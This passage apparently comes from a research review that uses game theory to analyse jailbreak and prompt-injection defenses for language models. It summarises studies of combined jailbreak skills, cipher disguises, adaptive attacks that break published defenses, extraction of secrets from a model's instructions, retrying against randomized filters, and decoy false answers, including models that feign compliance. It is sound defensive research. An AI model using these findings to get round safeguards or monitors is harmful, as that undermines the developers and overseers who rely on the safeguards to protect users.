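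The extended model in the same paper caps the total transfer that any one combination receives. The cap is meant to exclude cases where protecting against one combination covers them all, but it does not. Suppose that training against one particular combination protected fully against every other, and that no other effort transferred. If the defender spent one unit of effort on every combination, each would receive at most two units of protection, one from its own training and one from the special combination, so a cap of two would allow this case. Yet ten units spent on the special combination would stop all ten aims. How much combinations help the attacker therefore depends on how protection spreads in real systems.

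Several studies suggest that a model's robustness can extend well beyond the attacks it was trained on. *Adversarial Déjà Vu* (Dabas, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) finds that unseen jailbreaks can be explained as combinations of a few skills from earlier attacks, and that the explanation improves as the list of skills grows. Training a model on varied combinations of these skills, instead of on individual attacks, made it substantially more robust to unseen attacks. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) presents a defense that adjusts selected parts of a model's internals. After training on plain harmful requests alone, the defense rejected 96.44 percent of attacks. Adding two families of jailbreaks to the training raised this only to 96.58 percent.

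*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a commercial filter that its developers update in rounds as new threats appear. The updated filter scored between 92 and 97 on three published kinds of jailbreak that it had never trained on. The first version scored 21.56 on a category of misinformation about territorial sovereignty, and the score rose to 98.98 after training on that category. Protection carried over to new kinds of jailbreak but not to an unfamiliar kind of content. Transfer in Wu and colleagues' game has the same limit, since effort spent on one aim never helps with another.

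These are the developers' own tests, and most of the figures are averages over fixed sets of attacks. But the attacker's success in the game depends on the least protected combination. A filter that stops 96 percent of the attacks in a test set may stop almost none of a kind of attack the set leaves out.

### What a disguise costs the attacker

The formula also gives a disguised request the same value to the attacker as a plain one. In practice, a model that answers in metaphors or in code may answer badly. In the extended model, the value of an answer therefore shrinks toward zero as skills are added. Wu and colleagues prove that some finite number of skills is then best for the attacker. The table shows the attacker's payoff in the example with 20 skills when each skill removes a fixed share of the answer's remaining quality.

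| Quality lost per skill | One skill | Two skills | Three skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.900 | 0.989 | 0.998 |
| 0.5% | 0.896 | 0.980 | 0.983 |
| 1% | 0.891 | 0.970 | 0.969 |
| 5% | 0.855 | 0.893 | 0.856 |
| 10% | 0.810 | 0.801 | 0.728 |

A second skill is worth adding only if it lowers the answer's quality by less than about 9 percent, and a third only if the loss is less than about 0.9 percent. Even a small loss of quality therefore limits the attacker to one or two skills. The attacker still does well, because a single skill defeats most of this defender's budget.

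Researchers call such losses the jailbreak tax. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) found that some jailbreaks reduced a model's performance by up to 91 percent while others barely reduced it, and that larger versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 lost no less than smaller ones. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found instead that more capable models lost less. The researchers applied 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced testers, to five of Anthropic's Claude models and measured accuracy on multiple-choice science questions. The smallest model, Haiku 4.5, lost an average of 33.1 percent of its accuracy, while Opus 4.6, at its highest reasoning effort, lost 7.7 percent. The loss grew with the length of the text a jailbreak added and was larger on tasks that needed more reasoning.

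An attacker who responds optimally can choose a jailbreak that reduces the model's performance less than the average jailbreak does. The strongest automated attack that Zhu and colleagues tested reduced Opus 4.6's performance by only 2 percent. Against the three models that Anthropic protects with dedicated filters, it got 92 to 100 percent of harmful test prompts past the current filter. Zhu and colleagues work at Anthropic, and their results are more credible because they count against their own company's safeguards. Multiple-choice questions are only a stand-in for real misuse, though, and in a preliminary test on a longer task that the model carried out, a subset of the jailbreaks reduced performance by an average of 40 percent. The assumption of no quality loss now looks close to correct for short questions put to the most capable models, but it may not be for long tasks.

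### A budget that stays the same

A fixed budget stands for the practical limits on a defender, such as the cost of training, the delay a filter adds and the harmless requests that stricter safeguards would refuse. In the extended model, Wu and colleagues prove that extra budget has diminishing returns, meaning that each unit helps no more than the one before it. They suggest that this explains why safety gains level off in practice, but the result also allows constant returns. In the example with single skills and equally likely aims, every unit lowers the attacker's success rate by half a percentage point until 200 units stop every attack. Developers also repair safeguards after release, putting new effort where attackers have got through.

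The attacker has one more advantage in the extended model because the defender sees only a noisy signal of the attacker's aim, and this signal becomes less informative as the attacker combines more skills. This assumption is realistic, but none of the later results depend on it.

Wu and colleagues also attacked real models using ten skills. They counted an attack as a success when the prompt passed the filter and the answer helped at least slightly with the attacker's aim. Against GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, the success rate was 20 percent with two skills to choose from, 31 percent with five and 45 percent with ten. Combining skills in pairs raised it to 50 percent. Having more skills helped the attacker, as the game predicts, but the gain from pairs was small and the rates were far below those in the worked example. The experiment cannot test the formula itself, because nobody knows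 what budget the model's safeguards represent.

### Leading the attacker to a false weak spot

Since a larger budget cannot keep up with the number of combinations, Wu and colleagues propose misleading the attacker instead. The defender accepts some harmful requests but returns harmless, useless answers, so that one combination looks like a weak spot. The attacker then uses that combination for every aim, and the defender concentrates its real protection there, where one unit per aim is enough. In the example, which has ten aims, ten units reduce the attacker's success rate to zero, however many skills it could combine. Five units would cover half the aims, and the rate would be 0.5.

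Wu and colleagues describe this defense as provably optimal. The proof assumes that the attacker believes the false signal and then finds the best use of the budget. A Stackelberg follower would know about any policy of giving false answers and avoid the decoy.

Deception is still worthwhile within the game. With single skills, a defender who puts ten units into the decoy has ten left to protect one aim against the other 19 skills. An attacker who sees through the decoy succeeds about 95 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent without the decoy, and an attacker who is fooled never succeeds. The defender therefore gains if more than about 5 percent of attackers are fooled, and with three skills combined it loses almost nothing by trying. The main drawbacks are outside the game. An honest user whose question looks suspicious may get a false answer, and a false answer to a dangerous question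 can itself cause harm.

An attacker can spot a false answer if it can check it. Checking a computer program may take seconds, since the attacker can run it, while checking a chemical procedure may take weeks and cost a lot of money, so the same false answer can fool one attacker and not another. *Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026) tested how well false answers hold up in a different setting, open-weight models, which anyone can download and edit to remove their tendency to refuse. Russinovich trained such models to behave normally as released but to give confident, flawed answers to dangerous questions after someone removes the refusals.

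Seven of the eight models met the criteria Russinovich had set in advance. In those seven, 51 to 90 percent of answers to hazardous requests contained a serious error, 27 to 84 percentage points more than in undefended models after the same attack. An attacker can ask the same question many times and look for agreement. To make this less useful, Russinovich used training examples that falsified the same detail of a procedure in the same way each time. Combining 64 answers from Qwen3-14B still produced a fully usable procedure for 8.3 percent of the test prompts. The figure rose to 41.7 percent when the attacker had a perfect means of checking each answer. For some other models, simply comparing answers produced usable procedures considerably more often than it did for Qwen3-14B. Russinovich excludes attackers who already have a reliable source of the correct information, since they do not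 need the model.

Other researchers have built false answers into hosted models. *HoneyTrap* (2026) describes a system that detects harmful requests and wastes the attacker's time by misdirecting them while appearing to make progress. *Proactive defense against LLM Jailbreak* (2025) targets automated attacks, which keep revising a prompt until another model judges that the answer is harmful. The defense returns a harmless answer that looks harmful, so the attack stops too early. The defense works only while the attacker relies on a model that judges answers by their appearance.

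Wu and colleagues tested the idea by making their attack concentrate on the combinations that the target model defended best, without serving any false answers. This cut the attack's success rate by 40 percent on GPT-4 and 71 percent on GPT-3.5, and by amounts in between on two openly available models. The test measures what a defender would gain if deception always worked, and even then the attacks on GPT-4 succeeded about 31 percent of the time. In the game the figure would be zero, because the defender can make its chosen combination completely safe, whereas real safeguards let some attacks through even where they are strongest.

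### Leading within a conversation

Wu and colleagues' defender commits once, but a conversation with a language model has many turns. Han and Zhu (2025), in *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense*, treat each turn as a Stackelberg game. The attacker opens the conversation. In each round, the defender commits to a reply, which the attacker sees before choosing the next prompt. The conversation ends in a jailbreak, a safe exchange or a block. A jailbreak gives the attacker a payoff of 1 and the defender −1, and any other ending gives both 0.

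Backward induction applies as it does with two firms, but over more rounds, so the defender should judge a reply by where the conversation could go next. Han and Zhu give the example of a model that turns down a harmful request but offers a safer tip on the same subject. An outright refusal would have ended the exchange. The tip does no harm in itself, but it gives the attacker something to build on, and a follow-up question may succeed where the first request failed.

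The defender never loses anything by refusing under these payoffs, so refusing every request is an optimal strategy. Liu and colleagues ruled this out in their self-play by including benign requests.

Nobody can search every possible conversation, so Han and Zhu use a local condition. A conversation is in local equilibrium if the current prompt has not produced a jailbreak and similar prompts rarely would. The condition limits the average success of nearby prompts, though an attacker needs only one that works. Their defense, the Purple Agent, simulates how an attacker might continue. It stores every prompt that leads to a jailbreak, in the real conversation or in simulation, and blocks new prompts that closely resemble a stored one. The table gives the average number of successful jailbreaks over five runs by an attacking program that concentrates on the most promising lines of conversation.

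| Model | Rounds | Jailbreaks without the defense | Jailbreaks with the defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 200 | 79.0 | 39.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100 | 46.4 | 17.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100 | 36.0 | 23.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100 | 33.8 | 27.2 |
| Qwen-Plus | 100 | 31.0 | 18.0 |

The defense helped on all four models, but the attacker still succeeded many times within a single run. On Llama the improvement was smaller than the variation between runs. Han and Zhu note that the defense blocked few prompts and infer that it does not interfere with ordinary use, but they did not test it on ordinary requests. The method also requires a way to label answers as jailbreaks. A defender who had that label in time could withhold the answer and would not need to remember the prompt. The experiment shows that blocking prompts similar to past successes slows an attacker down, which is useful if the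 label arrives late. It provides little evidence about fixed safeguards, because this defense keeps changing during the conversation.

### Tests with attackers who adapt

The strongest evidence on fixed safeguards comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They tested 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections, adapting their attacks to each one. Most of the defenses had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Some of the new attacks were automated and could use large amounts of computing power, while others came from a competition with more than 500 human participants. The table groups the defenses by how they work. Its success rates are shares of test cases and can't be used to rank the defenses, because the benchmarks differed.

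| Kind of defense | Number tested | Success of adaptive automated attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | 3 | Over 95% on all three |
| Training on known attacks | 3 | 96% to 100% |
| Separate filters for inputs or outputs | 4 | Over 90% on three, 71% on the fourth |
| Hidden checks that the attacker does not know about | 2 | 76% on one, rising to 95% once the attacker knew its design; the other did no better than no defense |

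Two of the prompt-based defenses had let through as few as 1 percent of a fixed set of attacks, and one of the trained defenses had let through 2 percent. Those figures measure how a safeguard does against an attacker who does not adapt to it. Against the hidden check, an attacker who knew nothing of its design succeeded 76 percent of the time, and seeing the commitment raised that to 95 percent. Secrecy therefore gave that defense only limited protection.

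All three trained defenses relied on the hope that training on a varied set of attacks would protect against new ones, and all three failed against attacks designed for them. Nasr and colleagues compare this with image recognition, where training helped only when researchers searched for new attacks during training. Dabas and colleagues' gains from training on combinations may be real and still leave openings for a determined attacker.

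On a selected subset of cases, the automated search succeeded 69 percent of the time, while the human participants, taken together, succeeded in every case. Pooling the efforts of hundreds of people favors the human participants in this comparison, but a released model also faces many people at once. Nasr and colleagues deliberately set aside the resources an attack requires, so their results show that successful attacks exist, not that every attacker would have the resources to find one.

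Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* that one kind of defense held against an automated attacker. Most of the team work at Swept AI, which sells security testing. The team hid three secrets, such as an access code, in a model's instructions. The attacker tried to extract them with ten prompts per round for up to 500 rounds, learning from the answers. They tested nine configurations, including one with no defense and two that combined several defenses.

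| Defense | Rounds before a near-complete leak |
|---|---|
| Screening the user's input | 39 |
| Security rules in the instructions | 49 |
| Marking the user's text as data | 84 |
| Ranking the instructions above the user's text | 247 |
| Security rules before and after the user's text | 277 |
| Output filter | None in 500 |
| All defenses combined | None in 500 |

The output filter is ordinary program code, separate from the model, that blocks any answer containing pieces of the hidden instructions, and no prompt can override it. Deep and colleagues report no leaks in 15,000 attacks on the two configurations that included the filter, although the six runs of 5,000 attacks they describe would total 30,000. Their scoring, like the filter, detects only passages copied from the instructions. If the model had reworded a secret or written it in code, the filter would have let it through and the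 scoring would have missed the leak, a limitation they acknowledge.

The claim that only output filtering held also needs a qualification. With the filter removed, the combination of all the other defenses leaked in 23 of 5,000 attacks. The worst of these scored 0.10, and a single exposed secret scores 0.30, so by the study's own measure no secret got out. This result comes from one run against one model with its built-in safety filters switched off.

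An output filter avoids the problem of combinations because it searches the output for the protected content, so the same check works however the request is disguised. This is effective for a secret code, which is a known string of characters. But the same dangerous advice can take countless forms, and many jailbreaks disguise the answer as well as the question. Of the 28 jailbreaks that Zhu and colleagues tested, 19 used ciphers to hide both.

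### What a measured success rate tells the defender

The best response to a safeguard is the most successful attack anyone could send, and a test tries only some attacks. If *V*(*a*) is the success rate of attack *a*, then

$$\max_{a \,\in\, \text{attacks tested}} V(a) \;\le\; \max_{a \,\in\, \text{all attacks}} V(a).$$

The attack success rate measured in a test is therefore a lower bound on what the attacker's best response would achieve. This is also true of image classifiers, but the gap between the measured rate and the best response is harder to judge with language models, because no known automatic search reliably comes close to the best attack. Nasr and colleagues write that the most an evaluation can do is "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

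Longer testing tightens the bound. When Deep and colleagues placed security rules before and after the user's text, the worst leak scored 0.05 out of 1 in 25 rounds and 0.95 in 277 rounds. The attacker made almost no progress for a long time and then broke through in a single round, so low scores early in a test are weak evidence about what comes later.

If 15,000 independent attempts by the same method all fail, that method's true success rate is very probably below 0.02 percent, but this bound doesn't apply to methods the testers did not think of. Measured success rates can also mislead a developer who is comparing two safeguards, because one rate may be lower only because the testers' methods were less suited to that safeguard.

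An upper bound requires an argument that covers every possible attack. Such an argument exists for one narrow claim about the output filter, that it blocks any answer containing the secret word for word, whatever the prompt. Wu and colleagues' formula also covers every attack, but only within a game whose budget and transfer rates nobody has measured for a real system.

Even the lower bound holds only if the successes are real. Testers usually have a language model judge whether an answer is harmful, and the judge can be wrong, so Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand. Defenses that mislead attackers make judging harder. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) considers models that pretend to comply with harmful requests. If the judge mistakes their false answers for real help, the measured attack success rate will be high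 even though the model gave no real help, and a developer who relies on that rate may spend a limited budget on a weakness that does not exist.

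## Randomized safeguards: when drawing the defense at random helps

Suppose a developer has two filters. Filter A stops harmful requests written in code but passes those disguised as fiction, and filter B does the reverse. If the developer installs only one, an attacker who knows which one sends the kind of request it misses and succeeds every time. If the system instead picks one of the two at random for each request, with equal probability, the attacker must choose the kind of request before knowing the filter, and either kind gets through half the time. This is matching pennies again, so using each filter half the time is the developer's best strategy.

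Random patrols work for the same reason, but a guard can watch only one door at a time. A developer can run both filters on every request and block whatever either one flags, which stops every attack if no request gets past both. The case for randomizing therefore depends on what keeps the developer from combining the filters and on how many times the attacker can try.

### No best fixed classifier

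Much of the theory concerns two-class classifiers. In *Randomization matters*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) study such a classifier and an attacker who may shift each input by a small amount. The attacker gains 1 for each error it causes and incurs a penalty, either for each input it changes or for the distance it moves them. They prove that this game has no Nash equilibrium in pure strategies. If the penalty is per input changed, the attacker moves only the inputs close enough to the boundary between the classes to cross it. The classifier's best response is to relabel the strips along the boundary where the shifted inputs land, and the old attack is then no longer the attacker's best response.

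Pinot and colleagues also prove that for any single classifier, some mixture does better. The mixture keeps most of the weight on the original classifier and gives the rest to a second one, the best response to the attack on the original. Suppose the attacker gains 1 for fooling the classifier and loses 0.2 for each changed input. A successful attack on the original classifier alone then nets 0.8. If the original has 85 percent of the weight, the same attack nets only 0.65 on average. An attack that fools only the second classifier works 15 percent of the time, so its average gain of 0.15 is less than the penalty. The theorem doesn't quantify the improvement, which Pinot and colleagues note varies with the classifier and the data.

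*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) drops the penalty and lets the attacker randomize too. In its example, inputs lie on a line. Half belong to the negative class and sit at 0, and the other half belong to the positive class and are split evenly between −1 and +1. The attacker may move any input by at most 1. One classifier labels an input positive only if it lies below −½, and the other only if it lies above ½. Against either classifier alone, the attacker can cause an error on every input by moving the negative inputs to where the classifier labels them positive and the positive inputs to 0.

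If the defender chooses between the two classifiers with a fair coin, a negative input moved to either side is misclassified only half the time, and the error rate falls from 1 to ¾. If the attacker always moved negative inputs to the right, the defender could switch to the classifier that accepts only inputs on the left and cut the error rate to ½. So the attacker also has to toss a coin. When both sides randomize, neither can gain by changing its strategy alone.

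Meunier and colleagues prove that when both players can randomize, the lowest error rate the classifier can guarantee by moving first equals the highest error rate the attacker can guarantee by moving first. This extends von Neumann's minimax theorem to infinitely many classifiers and attacks. So the defender can also reveal its probabilities here without raising the error rate it can guarantee, as long as the attacker can't see which classifier is drawn.

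### When the weaknesses do not overlap

Mixing helps only if the classifiers fail on different attacks. Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, turn this into an exact formula. A classifier's risk *R* is its error rate when the attacker makes the most damaging change to each input. If the mixture uses classifier *h*ᵢ with probability *q*ᵢ, its risk is

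$$R(\text{mixture}) = \sum_i q_i\, R(h_i) - G.$$

*G*, the expected matching penny gap, is the average over all inputs of each input's gap. The gap for one input is the total probability of the classifiers that the attacker can fool one at a time, minus the largest total probability of classifiers that a single change can fool. For a harmful request and the two filters, the gap is 1 − ½ = ½, because the attacker can get past each filter but not past both with the same disguise. The filters' average risk on harmful requests is 1, so the mixture's risk is 1 − ½ = ½. A mixture has lower risk than its best member exactly when *G* is larger than the difference between the members' average risk and the best member's risk.

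The gap can be zero. If two filters give a request the same score and differ only in how strict they are, anything that passes the strict one also passes the lenient one, so mixing them only weakens the strict filter against attacks. At the other extreme, Gnecco Heredia and colleagues describe an infinite family of classifiers in which an attacker can always fool any one but never two at once. Each classifier alone has a risk of 1, but choosing among them uniformly at random brings the risk to zero. With ten such filters, each equally likely to be used, an attack would get through one time in ten.

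*On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2023) analyzes the case of two classifiers. Let *s* be the share of inputs on which the attacker can fool either classifier but not both at once. If *s* is larger than the difference between the two classifiers' risks, the unique best mixture is half and half, with a risk of (*R*₁ + *R*₂ − *s*)/2. Otherwise the defender should use the better classifier alone. For example, with risks of 0.5 and 0.6 and an *s* of 0.2, an even mixture has a risk of 0.45. If the second risk were 0.8, the even mixture would have a risk of 0.55, which is worse than using the first classifier alone. Because *s* cannot exceed either classifier's risk, adding a classifier with more than twice the risk of the other never helps.

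Dbouk and Shanbhag note that *s* is hard to make large in practice because an attack made for one network often works on another.

### Fixed rules that do as well

Meunier and colleagues' example shows that a mixture can beat both of its members and still be a poor choice. The mixture's error rate was ¾, but a classifier that labels every input negative has an error rate of ½ however the attacker moves the inputs, because it makes errors only on the positive half.

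Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove that with two classes, there is always a fixed rule whose risk is no higher than the mixture's. A mixture labels each input positive with some probability, and the fixed rule labels an input positive whenever that probability exceeds a suitable threshold. In the example, one threshold gives the rule "positive if either classifier labels it positive", with an error rate of 1. A higher threshold gives "positive only if both do", which never happens, and its error rate is ½. The mixture's error rate of ¾ is the average of the two. Drawing a threshold at random gains nothing because the thresholds differ only in strictness. The same change is the most damaging against all of them, so their matching penny gap is zero.

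The two filters work the same way when we also count harmless requests. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 requests are attacks, and each filter wrongly flags 2 percent of the harmless requests, with no harmless request flagged by both.

| Rule | Attacks that get through | Harmless requests blocked | Errors per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw one filter at random | 50 | 18 | 68 |
| Block if either filter flags | 0 | 36 | 36 |
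| Block only if both filters flag | 100 | 0 | 100 |

If each filter wrongly flagged 10 percent of harmless requests, the three rules would make 140, 180 and 100 errors, so the developer would do best to use the third rule, which lets everything through. In both cases one of the fixed rules makes fewer errors than flipping the coin. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues conclude that randomizing over a set of two-class classifiers cannot help if the set already contains all the threshold rules that its mixtures produce.

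*Distributional Adversarial Loss* (Ahmadi, Bhandari and colleagues, 2024) gives a way to remove the randomness from any randomized classifier, including one that adds random noise to its inputs. The defender makes a fixed set of random draws in advance and answers every input with the majority vote over them. If no attack fools the randomized classifier more than 20 percent of the time, enough votes will give the right answer against every possible attack, even if the attacker knows the draws, with a probability as close to one as the defender wants. The number of votes in the theorem grows with the logarithm of the number of possible attacks. For CIFAR-10 photographs and the usual limit on pixel changes, it is nearly ten million.

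A majority vote over draws fixed in advance works only if attacks fail more than half the time. An attack on the two filters succeeds exactly half the time, and the vote would always match whichever filter was drawn more often, so the attacker would win every time. The defender therefore needs to keep the draw secret when a single attack works at least half the time, but can in principle do without secrecy when attacks work clearly less often.

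Ahmadi and colleagues compared a vote among 11 networks, each trained with its own fixed set of random image filters, with an earlier method that took a majority vote over 30 fresh draws. The fixed version was slightly more accurate under every attack, for example 63.0 against 62.5 percent under PGD, a multi-step attack that follows the slope of the loss. But both methods scored higher under AutoAttack than under PGD, and AutoAttack is usually the more damaging test. The attacks may therefore have missed weaknesses in both methods, so the experiment is only weak evidence that fixing the draws does not reduce accuracy under attack.

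### Where a random draw still has an advantage

A defender who draws one of four classifiers at random runs only that classifier on each input, which takes less computing time than running all four. The difference matters on a phone or in a service that handles millions of requests.

Randomness can also help when there are more than two classes. Suppose a system sorts messages into three equally common classes, and an attacker can disguise any message to look identical to a disguised message from either of the other classes. A fixed rule must assign each of the three kinds of lookalike to one class. A class is safe only if both of its lookalikes are assigned to it, so at most one class is safe and the rule fails on at least two-thirds of messages. A rule that tosses a coin between the two possible classes fails on only half. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues point to an earlier example with the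 same kind of gap. In *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025) study such problems with graph theory and find that randomization can matter a great deal. A filter that either blocks or passes a request has only two classes, but a language model can respond in more ways, so the two-class result doesn't settle whether randomization helps the model itself.

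Randomizing has a third advantage when each change reduces the attacker's payoff, as in Pinot and colleagues' game. In the spam example from the Stackelberg prediction game, spam scored 7, each point of evasion reduced the spammer's payoff by 1, and delivery added 2. The best fixed threshold was 5, with a loss of 50. Suppose the filter instead draws each message's threshold uniformly at random between 5 and 7. A spammer who lowers the score by 1 point gets through half the time, so the expected gain of 1 only offsets the evasion, and every other change up to 2 points also breaks even. If the draw slightly favors lower thresholds, every change reduces the spammer's payoff, so the spammer changes nothing and the filter blocks all the spam.

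If four legitimate messages score 5.5 and one scores 6.5, this rule blocks an average of 1.75 of them, and the loss falls from 50 to 17.5. *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (2021) analyzes a more general game between a classifier and an attacker and also finds an optimal defense that draws at random among threshold classifiers. The two-class theorem doesn't apply here because it assumes the attacker can make any change within a limit for free.

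### A claimed gain and its re-test

Early measurements greatly overstated the benefit of randomization. Pinot and colleagues trained one network on attacks in the usual way and a second on images altered to fool the first, then chose between them at random, using the first network 80 percent of the time. On CIFAR-10, they reported that this mixture classified 55 percent of images correctly under attack, against 42 percent for ordinary adversarial training. Their attack followed the slope of the two networks' average loss, which seemed a fair way to adapt it to the mixture.

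*Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) proved that, for simple linear classifiers, following the average loss amounts to attacking an averaged classifier that may not be in the mixture. An example from Meunier and colleagues shows how such an attack can fail. An input at 0, whose true label is negative, fools one classifier if it moves left and the other if it moves right. The two slopes cancel, so the attack leaves the input where it is and the test records no error, although a step in either direction would succeed half the time.

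Dbouk and Shanbhag's own attack, ARC, takes the networks one at a time, starting with the one the mixture uses most often. For each network, it looks for a change that fools that network and keeps the change only if it does not make the mixture more accurate. They proved that, for two-class linear classifiers that were all correct before the attack, ARC finds a damaging change whenever one exists. The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly under attack for pairs of networks they trained by Pinot and colleagues' method.

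| Image set and network | Single network | Mixture, attack on the average loss | Mixture, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 45.7 | 61.1 | 40.7 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 51.7 | 61.6 | 47.4 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-4 | 51.9 | 63.9 | 48.7 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 24.3 | 35.9 | 19.5 |

In every case the mixture was worse than the single network it was meant to improve. The same was true for the other networks and image sets tested. For the ResNet-20 pair, the tests also varied the probability of drawing each network, and the best choice was always to use the first one alone.

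Their 2023 results explain why. An attacker can always fool the second network in such a pair, so a mixture of the two can be right more than half the time only if the first network alone is. In Pinot and colleagues' test, the first network was right on 42 percent of images. If its partner was as weak as Dbouk and Shanbhag found, no mixture could have been right on more than 50 percent, and the reported 55 percent was too high.

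In the re-test, Dbouk and Shanbhag also took three networks that an earlier project had trained to have different weaknesses. Each was right about 87 percent of the time on images altered to fool one of the others. But when ARC attacked an even mixture of the three, the mixture was right only 14.9 percent of the time. If no change could fool two networks at once, it would have been right about two-thirds of the time. Attacks made for one network rarely transferred to the others, yet ARC found attacks that fooled several at once. A developer who tests filter B only against the attacks that beat filter A could likewise miss attacks that beat both.

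Later work has produced smaller gains that have held up better. Dbouk and Shanbhag's 2023 paper proposes a training method that adds networks one by one and trains each on attacks against the whole mixture, including the new network. Under the ARC attack, a random choice among four ResNet-18 networks classified 52.1 percent of CIFAR-10 images correctly, against 48.7 percent for one network. Averaging the outputs of four networks trained by a rival method gave 52.2 percent but took four times the computation, so the mixture's main benefit in this test was saving computing time. Its accuracy may still be overstated, since Gnecco-Heredia argues in *Adversarial attacks for mixtures of classifiers* (2023) that existing attacks on mixtures are inadequate and proposes a new one.

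### Repeated attempts

All these results count a single attempt on each input. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues define risk as a long-run average and note that other researchers have studied an attacker who can make several independent attempts and needs only one error. The right measure depends on the harm. The average suits spam, because a spammer's income grows with the share of messages delivered, so halving that share halves the damage. Someone who wants instructions for a weapon needs only one good answer, so the relevant measure is the chance that at least one attempt succeeds.

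If the system makes a fresh draw for every request and each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

With the two filters, each attempt succeeds with probability *p* = 0.5, so an attacker who makes ten attempts has a 99.9 percent chance of at least one success. A much better mixture, with *p* = 0.05, only delays the attacker, whose chance of at least one success is 40 percent after ten attempts and 99.4 percent after a hundred. On average, the attacker needs 1/*p* attempts to succeed, which is 2 for the two filters and 20 for the better mixture.

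Random spam thresholds have the same weakness. A spammer who edits a message once to lower its score by 1 point and then sends it five times gets at least one copy through 97 percent of the time.

Failures do give the developer something to act on. Suppose that after each failed attempt the developer bans the attacker with probability *d*. Every attempt then ends in success with probability *p*, in a ban with probability (1 − *p*)*d*, or in neither, in which case the attacker tries again. The chance that a success comes before a ban is

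$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,d}.$$

| Success per attempt (*p*) | *d* = 1% | *d* = 10% | *d* = 20% | *d* = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

With the two filters, the attacker still succeeds 91 percent of the time if the chance of a ban is 10 percent, and 50 percent of the time even if the ban is immediate. If each attempt has a success probability *p* of 0.05 and the ban probability *d* is 0.2, the attacker's overall chance falls to 21 percent. Bans become effective once *d* is several times larger than *p*, so combining them with randomization works well only if each attempt is already unlikely to succeed.

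Randomization also makes the bans possible. An attacker who knows a fixed filter's weakness is never caught, so the defender has no grounds for a ban. Against a random mixture of filters, even a perfectly informed attacker sometimes sends a request that the system catches.

The developer cannot raise *d* freely, because honest users also trigger filters. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 0.2 percent of harmless requests and each flag leads to a ban 20 percent of the time. About a third of users who send 1,000 harmless requests would then lose their accounts. An attacker may also open new accounts. If each account has a 21 percent chance of success, ten accounts give about a 90 percent chance of at least one success.

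### One draw per request or one per user

A developer could instead draw a filter once for each user and keep it, but the attacker would then learn from each failure. If a request in code fails, the user's filter must be A, and a second attempt disguised as fiction will succeed. With a fresh draw for every request, a failure gives no information about the next draw, so the second attempt still succeeds only half the time.

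The comparison changes if the attacker has only one of the two disguises. It eventually gets through if the defender draws a new filter for each attempt, but if the defender draws one filter per user, half of these attackers face the filter that stops them and can never succeed.

| | Attacker with both disguises | Attacker with one disguise |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh draw per request, ten attempts | 99.9% | 99.9% |
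| One draw per user, ten attempts | 100% | 50% |
| Fresh draw per request, 10% chance of a ban after each failure | 91% | 91% |
| One draw per user, 10% chance of a ban after each failure | 95% | 50% |

More filters widen the difference for an attacker who knows every filter's weakness. Suppose there are ten filters, each with a different weakness. With one draw per user, the attacker can try each attack once and is certain to succeed within ten attempts. With a fresh draw for each attempt, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 65 percent. Fresh draws are therefore better against this attacker, while one draw per user is better against people who copy a single jailbreak from the internet. The advantage of one draw per user shrinks if attackers can open several accounts, since each new account brings a new draw. Redrawing on a schedule falls between the two.

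A developer can also compute the draw from the request's text and a secret key, so that the same request always gets the same filter. Resending a request then achieves nothing, but rewording it slightly produces a new draw, so this mainly stops attackers who don't vary their requests.

### Language models that already answer at random

A language model usually randomizes even when no one designed it to, because it samples each token of its answer from a probability distribution. The model can refuse a jailbreak on one attempt and answer it fully on the next. An attack success rate measured with one attempt per prompt therefore estimates the average of *p* over prompts. Counting an attack as successful if any of several attempts works gives a rate at least as high.

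Retrying can raise an attacker's chance of success above the rate measured per attempt, by an amount that depends on how the successes are spread across prompts. Suppose a test finds that 1 percent of attempts succeed. If every prompt works 1 percent of the time, independently at each attempt, an attacker who sends one prompt a hundred times has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. If 1 percent of the prompts always work and the rest never do, repeating a prompt doesn't improve the odds, and the attacker has to find one that works. Limits on repeated requests would help in the first case, while the second requires fixing how the model handles the prompts that get through. To tell the cases apart, a tester has to send each prompt many times and record how often it succeeds.

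## Safeguards that change over time

Many organizations make employees change their passwords every 90 days. A stolen password is useful only until the next change, so even an unnoticed theft does limited damage. Security researchers call this a moving-target defense, one that changes its configuration over time so that what attackers learn about it goes out of date.

A defense that changes over time needs a set of configurations, such as all possible passwords, and a rule for when to switch and what to switch to. The attacker has to spend time or money learning about the current configuration, and that knowledge has to stop being useful after a switch. Each switch also takes resources, if only the effort of memorizing a new password.

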